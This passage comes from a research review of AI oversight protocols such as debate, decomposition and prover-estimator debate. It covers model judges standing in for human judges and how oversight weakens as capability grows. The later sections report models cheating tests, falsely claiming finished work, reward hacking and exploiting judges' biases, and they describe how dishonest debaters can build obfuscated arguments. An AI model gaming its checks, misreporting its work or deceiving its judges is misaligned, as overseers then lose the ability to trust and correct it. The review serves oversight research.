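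The last two columns show how much the starting point matters. Accuracy changes by

change = (1 − a) × c − a × d

where a is the share of answers that were right before the debate, c is the share of wrong answers that the debate corrected, and d is the share of right answers that it reversed. A judge who starts at 85% has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to lose.

People corrected 35% of their wrong answers and lost 11% of their right ones. If they had started at 85.3%, like Claude Sonnet 4, the same rates would have lowered their accuracy to about 81%. If Claude Sonnet 4 had started at people's 41.3%, its own rates would have raised its accuracy to about 47%. These rates might change with starting accuracy, since the few questions a strong model gets wrong may be especially hard. Still, GPT-5.2 and both Gemini models corrected a larger share of their mistakes than people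 did, so their smaller gains are not evidence that debate works worse for them.

The small open models did worse for a different reason. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, in large part because it favored whichever argument came first. It was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. Results from judges like these reflect this bias more than the effect of debate.

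### Giving a model a false belief

Carro and colleagues tried to remove the models' advantage in starting accuracy by telling them what to believe. The instructions gave the judge a true general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft exist, in half the runs and a false one in the other half. This lowered the large models' average starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%, close to people's. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10, similar to the gains in the combined human groups. The other three models' accuracy changed by less than 2 points.

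The averages don't show how differently the judges changed their minds. Among people in the debate-only group who began with a false general belief, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44%. Under the same condition, the debate strengthened the false belief in two models, and accuracy fell from 13% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 17% to 6% for GPT-5.2.

A belief injected into a model is an imperfect copy of one that a person holds. People's general beliefs matched their answers to the specific question 67% of the time, compared with 87% for the models. For example, a person may believe that no supersonic airliner ever flew and still have a vague memory of Concorde. The models also had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view but to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons. A model that keeps its false belief may just be following the first instruction,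 so its answers are weak evidence of how hard people are to persuade.

Rahman and colleagues used similar methods in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which covered claims about COVID-19 and climate change. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, models given personas with particular beliefs were more accurate than both people and models without personas. In the newer study, models with assigned beliefs were about as accurate as people. Debate beat consultancy in the 2025 study, but in the newer study it did not when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge.

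The topics may explain some of this, since most people had opinions about COVID-19 but few have any about mirror-image molecules. Whatever the reason, researchers can't take a correction from one study, such as subtracting ten points from a model's score, and apply it to another.

### What follows for decomposition

Decomposition adds another difficulty, because it is meant to relieve limits that people have and models don't. An official can't read 400 pages in an evening, but many models can read them in one pass. If splitting the flood report doesn't help a model judge, that may be because the model could already handle the whole report. The same split might still help the official a great deal.

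A protocol that works with a model as the judge can also fail when a person takes that role. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses a review in which a person accepts a claim only after it passes a series of small checks. The review's guarantees depend on how often the person does a check correctly, which depends on effort, expertise and fatigue. The paper simulates reviews with a second language model as the checker, but states that these simulations do not estimate human reliability.

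Whether the protocol is usable can depend on that missing number. As with Ought's weakest-link rule, small errors add up. Suppose a true claim has to pass ten independent checks. If a model carries out each check correctly 99.5% of the time, the claim will pass about 95% of the time, but if a tired official carries out each one correctly 95% of the time, it will pass only about 60% of the time. A researcher who tested the protocol only with the model wouldn't notice that it rejects about two in five true claims when people use it.

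Combining judges' votes raises a similar problem. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three after the fact and took a majority vote. The groups' accuracy went from 43.1% to 62.5%. If each person is right 58.6% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three would be right about 63% of the time, so these judges may not have shared many mistakes. For copies of Claude Sonnet 4, enlarging the panel from three to seven made no significant difference. But the researchers had assigned most of the judges in these panels the same belief, and the vote usually followed it, so panels like these can't show how many people should judge a step in a tree.

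### Correcting model verdicts with human ones

Researchers don't have to choose between a large model sample and a small human one. *Prediction-powered inference* is a statistical method that combines them. Suppose people judge 200 debates, and a model judges the same 200 and another 10,000. An estimate of how accurate people would be across all such debates is

estimate = H + λ × (M₁ − M₂)

Here H is people's accuracy on the 200 debates, M₁ is the model's accuracy on the 10,000, and M₂ is the model's accuracy on the 200. The weight λ sets how much the model's results count.

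If people judge 58% of the 200 debates correctly, and the model judges 75% of those and 80% of the 10,000 correctly, the 200 were probably a little harder than average. With λ = 0.5, half of the model's 5-point difference is added to the human score, which raises the estimate from 58% to 60.5%. The model's higher overall accuracy doesn't distort the estimate, because it raises both of the model's scores equally and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

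The method is useful only if people and the model tend to succeed on the same debates. In the best case, with a very large model sample and the best choice of λ, it multiplies the variance of the estimate by

1 − ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between people's and the model's correct verdicts. Since variance shrinks in proportion to the number of human judgements, ρ² is also the share of those judgements that the researchers can save.

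If the correlation between the model and human judges were 0.41, as Shi and colleagues found between unaided people and a model on other tasks, the model would save only about 17% of the human judgements, because the share saved is the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.9 would save 81%. The roughly 84,000 judgements needed to compare Ought's two depths would fall to about 70,000 in the first case and 16,000 in the second.

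A poorly chosen λ can increase the variance. If the two sets of verdicts vary equally and have a correlation of 0.41, setting λ to 1 makes the variance 18% higher than with the human judgements alone.

A very accurate model can also be poorly suited to this purpose. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people were right 57.6% of the time after a debate and GPT-5.2 was right 90.4% of the time. Even if GPT-5.2 had been right on every question that people got right, the correlation couldn't have exceeded 0.38, which would have limited the saving to 14%. Researchers would do better with a model that predicts how likely *people* are to get each debate right, even if it is worse at judging debates itself.

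It isn't clear how good such predictions could be. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) compared 50 models with people in 258 experiments on commonsense reasoning, such as deciding who is to blame for an accident. In the text experiments, the best model had an average squared correlation of 0.59 with people's answers, while two halves of the human sample agreed with each other at 0.93.

If debates worked the same way, a model could cut the number of human judgements needed by up to 59%. That figure is probably optimistic, because *COGGYM* compares average answers across many people, and individuals are harder to predict. Repeated runs of the same model also gave very similar answers, so 100 runs can't replace 100 different people.

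The correction applies only to the kind of debate that people judged. The human judges have to see a random sample of the debates that the model judges, with the same protocol and experts. If a more persuasive debater replaces the current one, the researchers need new human judgements, because the new debater's arguments may mislead people in ways they don't mislead the model.

### What to leave to models and what to ask people

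Researchers can answer some questions with stand-ins alone, such as whether a verdict changes when the arguments swap places, whether an expert follows the rules, and whether the software loses answers, as it did in the study by Shi and colleagues. If a developer plans to use a model as the judge during training, that model is no longer a stand-in, and its own accuracy is the figure that matters. Researchers can also use cheap model runs to look for arguments that make a protocol fail, then show the most promising ones to people.

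Any ranking of protocols needs to be confirmed with human judges, as does any claim that deeper trees improve accuracy. A sensible approach is to test many versions of a protocol with several unrelated model judges, then give people a random sample of trials from the two or three most informative versions. These should include a version that did badly with the models but that there is good reason to think would help people, so that the choice of what to test with people doesn't depend only on what works for models.

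Experiments on human limits need human participants throughout. A model can't show how often an official misses a condition in her fiftieth paragraph of the evening, which subquestions she would think to ask, or whether her confidence helps predict her mistakes. The experiment on pre-filled answers also needs people, because it would measure how readily they accept such answers, and a model might accept them more or less readily.

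## Would success in a testbed carry over to systems more capable than people?

Even a result confirmed with human judges covers only work that researchers can grade. To extend it to more capable systems whose work nobody can grade, somebody has to argue that a protocol which led judges to the right verdicts in a testbed will do so again, provided that:

1. The tasks that matter split into parts as well as the test tasks did.
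2. The judges' errors on the parts stay small and independent.
3. The experts in the test deceived as skilfully as a stronger system would.
4. The verdicts stay reliable when a model trains on them.

Elasky and colleagues describe a similar argument, a safety case for debate that Buhl and colleagues sketched in 2025. The argument depends on a trustworthy reward signal and on further assumptions about how training converges and how widely the model explores. Experiments can't prove such assumptions for systems that don't exist yet, but they can make each one more or less plausible.

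### Do important tasks split as well as test tasks?

Critics of factored cognition think that good ways to split a problem are rare. A car factory can give doors and engines to different teams because somebody has worked out exactly where the parts meet. For most intellectual work, nobody has found such boundaries, and a firm that could find them reliably would make a fortune. They also doubt that office politics is the main obstacle to coordination, since start-ups of about twenty people who all want the company to succeed still struggle to coordinate. Supervising advanced AI this way would require that nearly every important problem can be split, and that its parts can be split too, because a single part that can't be could make the whole answer wrong.

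Testbeds built out of smaller questions, such as MuSiQue, can hide this difficulty.

Supporters reply that a company has to teach its procedures to every new recruit, but a developer could spend a year refining one procedure and then give it to every copy of an AI system at almost no extra cost. They add that decomposition could use far more workers than any organisation has. If every worker can ask two subquestions, a tree a hundred levels deep has about 10³⁰ workers at the bottom.

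The point about procedures is the stronger of the two because researchers can test it. The relay's players had no agreed way of working, and a new experiment could give a team several weeks to develop one before the task started. The point about scale is harder to assess. Organisations achieve things that individuals can't, but they usually become harder to run as they grow. No experiment with people has been close to the size that supporters have in mind.

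Large trees may also fail in ways that rarely appear in small ones. Suppose one worker in 10,000 ignores the question and sends back an alarming claim, such as a warning that the old flood wall is about to collapse, and everyone above passes it on because it seems too important to leave out. An experiment with 50 workers would produce such a message about once in 200 trials. A tree with a million workers would produce about 100, and the most gripping one would have the best chance of reaching the top, true or not. Workers could send surprising claims to fresh copies for checking, or test them by experiment where possible, but only trials with a large tree would show whether these precautions were enough.

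Bowkis and colleagues expect some parts of an assessment to remain judgement calls. They give an example from research on whether a new AI system is *scheming*, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Researchers often experiment on a *model organism*, a model that they have deliberately given some flaw, and must then judge how much the experiment reveals about the new system. They can't settle this by calculation, and a misjudgement could invalidate every conclusion that relies on the experiment.

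Testbeds are likely to contain few parts like this, because researchers can't score a question without an agreed answer. That makes it hard to settle the open question of whether such parts are easier to judge than the whole. Researchers could start by reporting accuracy separately for the parts on which specialists disagree. If all of a protocol's advantage came from the other parts, its average score would be a poor guide to how well it would work on research of this kind.

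### Will judges' errors stay small and independent?

Voting works much better when judges make unrelated mistakes. In a testbed, researchers can measure how often two judges miss the same step, but that may not be enough because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, pieces of evidence can depend on each other as a group even when no two of them are correlated. For example, if someone tosses two coins and records whether they match, any two of the three results are unrelated, yet any two determine the third. These dependencies can also change suddenly, as when a new model learns a trick that researchers in several earlier studies had assumed was impossible.

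Errors that look random in a test may become systematic once an expert learns to cause them. Carro and colleagues use the term *judge hacking* for AI systems that learn to exploit a judge's biases. Suppose city officials tend to trust any claim with a precise figure. With ordinary summaries, this habit leads to an occasional mistake. But an expert who has noticed it can put a figure into every false step, and adding more officials with the same habit wouldn't help.

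The usual proposal is a jury whose members have different weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026), which found that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Their own experiments offer some support. With weighted voting, the accuracy of groups of people rose from 45.8% before a debate to 65.3% after it. When similar judges discussed a debate, those in the minority abandoned correct initial beliefs more often than false ones, while in diverse panels they abandoned false ones more often.

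However, nobody had trained the debaters in these experiments to exploit a jury. A diverse jury helps against the mistakes judges happen to make, but an expert who practised against the same jury might find a weakness most of its members share.

### When neither side can find the flaw

In the prime-counting debate, Bob wins because he knows which half of the range contains Alice's mistake. A debater with limited computing power may not know where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters can often exploit this with an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate.

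They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test proves that it has prime factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no prime factor below some number X and that there is none above it. At least one of these is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without making progress on factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time.

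Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat a debate in practice, because the honest debater might be able to explain why a flaw in the test would be easier to find than the missing factors. But they believed they could construct obfuscated arguments that were hard to tell from honest ones for every physics question they were studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string.

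In the flood wall example, suppose an expert claims that the wall is safe and supports this with a calculation of 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong. The opposing expert knows that the conclusion is false, because a scale model of the wall gave way, but can't tell which step is wrong. The official, who acts as judge, has time to check 20 steps, which gives her a 2% chance of finding the error. If she starts out 50% confident that the calculation is sound and finds no error, she should end up only 50.5% confident. To reach 95%, she would have to check 948 steps without finding an error.

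The opposing expert can describe the scale model, but the first expert can reply that the test must also contain a mistake somewhere. The official then has two long arguments, and each expert is sure the other's is wrong but can't say where.

The dishonest expert doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for constructing these arguments. The debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then repeats the process to argue for that subclaim. A testbed with planted errors misses this kind of deception, because the dishonest expert there usually knows what it is hiding and an honest opponent has a fair chance of finding it.

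Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or can withstand a few errors. Suppose an argument that a wall is safe has 1,000 steps, and the wall would be unsafe only if at least 100 of them were wrong. If 100 were wrong, an official who checked 20 steps at random would find at least one error about 88% of the time.

The problem also weakened the theoretical case for debate, which had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. By analogy, debaters with realistic limits can establish only conclusions in a much more modest class, MA, which have short proofs that a fast checker using random numbers can verify.

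One way to avoid obfuscation is to make the debater write out the entire argument in a form that people can judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this version can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the version that another AI system could check is short.

### How prover-estimator debate responds

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw:

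1. Alice, the *prover*, answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims.
2. Bob, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and says whether his probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge.

Suppose Alice presents the flawed 1,000-step calculation. Bob gives every step a 99.9% chance of being right, but he can still reject the conclusion, because one wrong step is enough to sink it. Alice now has to show that he is wrong about a particular step. In a simplified version of the scoring, she says that his probability for a step is too low, and gains 0.001 points if the step is right or loses 0.999 if it is wrong. Since she doesn't know where the flaw is, her average gain is

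0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as the prover does.

But Bob can use the same tactic against an honest argument. If all 1,000 steps are right, he can still give each one a probability of 99.9% and reject the conclusion, and Alice gains only 0.001 points by challenging him. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires *stability*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly affect the truth of the conclusion.

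A conclusion with several independent supports can be stable. Suppose engineers test the wall's safety in five independent ways, each 90% likely to be right, and accept the majority result, which is right about 99% of the time. If Bob lowers each probability to 80%, the figure is still 94%. He would have to lower them all below 50% to make the conclusion less likely than not. He would then be wrong by more than 40 points on every subclaim, and Alice could easily win by challenging him.

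If Alice can't find a stable argument for her answer, the protocol rejects it even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish true answers from false ones when an argument is unstable. That is reasonable, because accepting a false answer is usually worse than rejecting a correct one. But if most correct answers have only unstable arguments, the protocol will approve very few answers.

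Nobody knows how common stable arguments are. Independent support is hard to confirm because, for example, five tests of a wall might all rely on the same soil survey. The proof also assumes that people judge correctly at the bottom of the tree and that the estimator has roughly as much computing power as the prover. It describes an equilibrium in which Bob has found a good response to a fixed Alice, and training may not reach it. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem, which had defined stability using a subclaim's probability given the other subclaims instead of its overall probability.

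A proof can't meet the milestone on deception, because that requires judges to resist being deceived by a real expert. But it does suggest a useful experiment, which is to test how often honest experts can find stable arguments for questions people care about.

### What happens as the capability gap grows?

Oversight can also fail simply because the system is much stronger than its overseer. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, models oversight as a game between players of unequal ability and estimates how the overseer's chance of success depends on the gap. The players have Elo scores, a type of rating best known from chess. A player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score

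1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

which is about 91% for a gap of 400 points.

A player with more general ability isn't always better at a particular kind of oversight, so each player also has a separate score for each oversight game. This score is flat among players too weak to play the game at all, rises steadily with general ability after that, and levels off once players have mastered the game.

The figure for debate comes from a theoretical study of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The estimated success rate was 51.7% at a gap of 400 points in general ability, and lower for stronger systems. If the process took four steps, each equally likely to succeed, an overall rate of 51.7% would mean that each step succeeded about 85% of the time.

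This is a forecast rather than a milestone, and it depends heavily on where the curves level off. It will be too pessimistic if debating skill stops improving soon after today's best models, because the stronger side's advantage will then stop growing, and too optimistic if skill keeps improving for longer than the curves suggest. Researchers can't be sure where skill levels off until models reach that point.

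The framework would provide better evidence if researchers used it to predict a new model's debate results before running the debates. Testbed results also need to include the gap in strength between judge and expert, because 84% accuracy against an expert slightly stronger than the judge is little evidence of accuracy against one 400 points stronger.

### Does the signal survive training?

Training a model on judges' verdicts can quickly make those verdicts unreliable, even if they looked reliable at first. Suppose judges accept 4% of a model's faulty answers, and each round of training doubles the ratio of faulty answers they accept to those they reject. Without becoming any less careful, the judges would accept 57% of the faulty answers after five rounds and 98% after ten.

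Models already exploit weak checks. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29% of samples.

Supporters of debate can reply that the opponent trains too. When one debater finds a kind of error that the judge overlooks, the other has an incentive to point it out. This should slow the exploitation, as long as the opponent can find the error and the judge understands the objection. Obfuscated arguments are dangerous because they keep the opponent from finding the error.

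Carro and colleagues summarise the experiments on training so far. In 2024, researchers found that training debaters through self-play, in which a model practises against itself, made judges more accurate. In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained debaters by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, with a weaker language model as the judge. Accuracy on mathematical reasoning rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The same year, Kenton and colleagues provided the first evidence that debate training reduces *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward in a way its developers didn't intend, compared with standard reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model supplies the ratings instead of people.

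Both effects that Wells and colleagues found can happen at once. In an invented example, a model gets 50 of 100 problems right before training, and the judge approves 60 answers, including all the correct ones. After training, the model gets 60 right and the judge approves 90, again including all the correct ones. The model gets 10 more problems right, but the judge now approves 30 of its 40 wrong answers, up from 10 of 50. Researchers can see this in mathematics because they know the answers, but on a task that nobody can check, they would see only that approval had risen from 60% to 90%.

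The study by Wells and colleagues therefore meets the last milestone only in a narrow sense. That milestone is a model that behaves better after training on the verdicts. The model in the study did become more accurate, but the judge hacking suggests that the gain might not last under longer or stronger training.

The result from Kenton and colleagues comes closer, because it compares two ways of training and measures a kind of misbehaviour that oversight is supposed to prevent. But it compares debate with AI feedback, so it doesn't show that debate would improve on ordinary human ratings. Because it tests debate, it is also only indirect evidence that decomposition, with a group of judges who each see one part, could train a model safely.

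Carro and colleagues consider it an open challenge to prevent models from exploiting their judges. Researchers can look for exploitation by keeping some judges out of training. If approval from the training judges keeps rising while approval from the others levels off, the model has probably begun to exploit the first group. Specialists can confirm this when they are able to grade the work. If a system outperformed every specialist, researchers would have only the judges kept out of training to rely on, and those judges might share the weakness the model had found.
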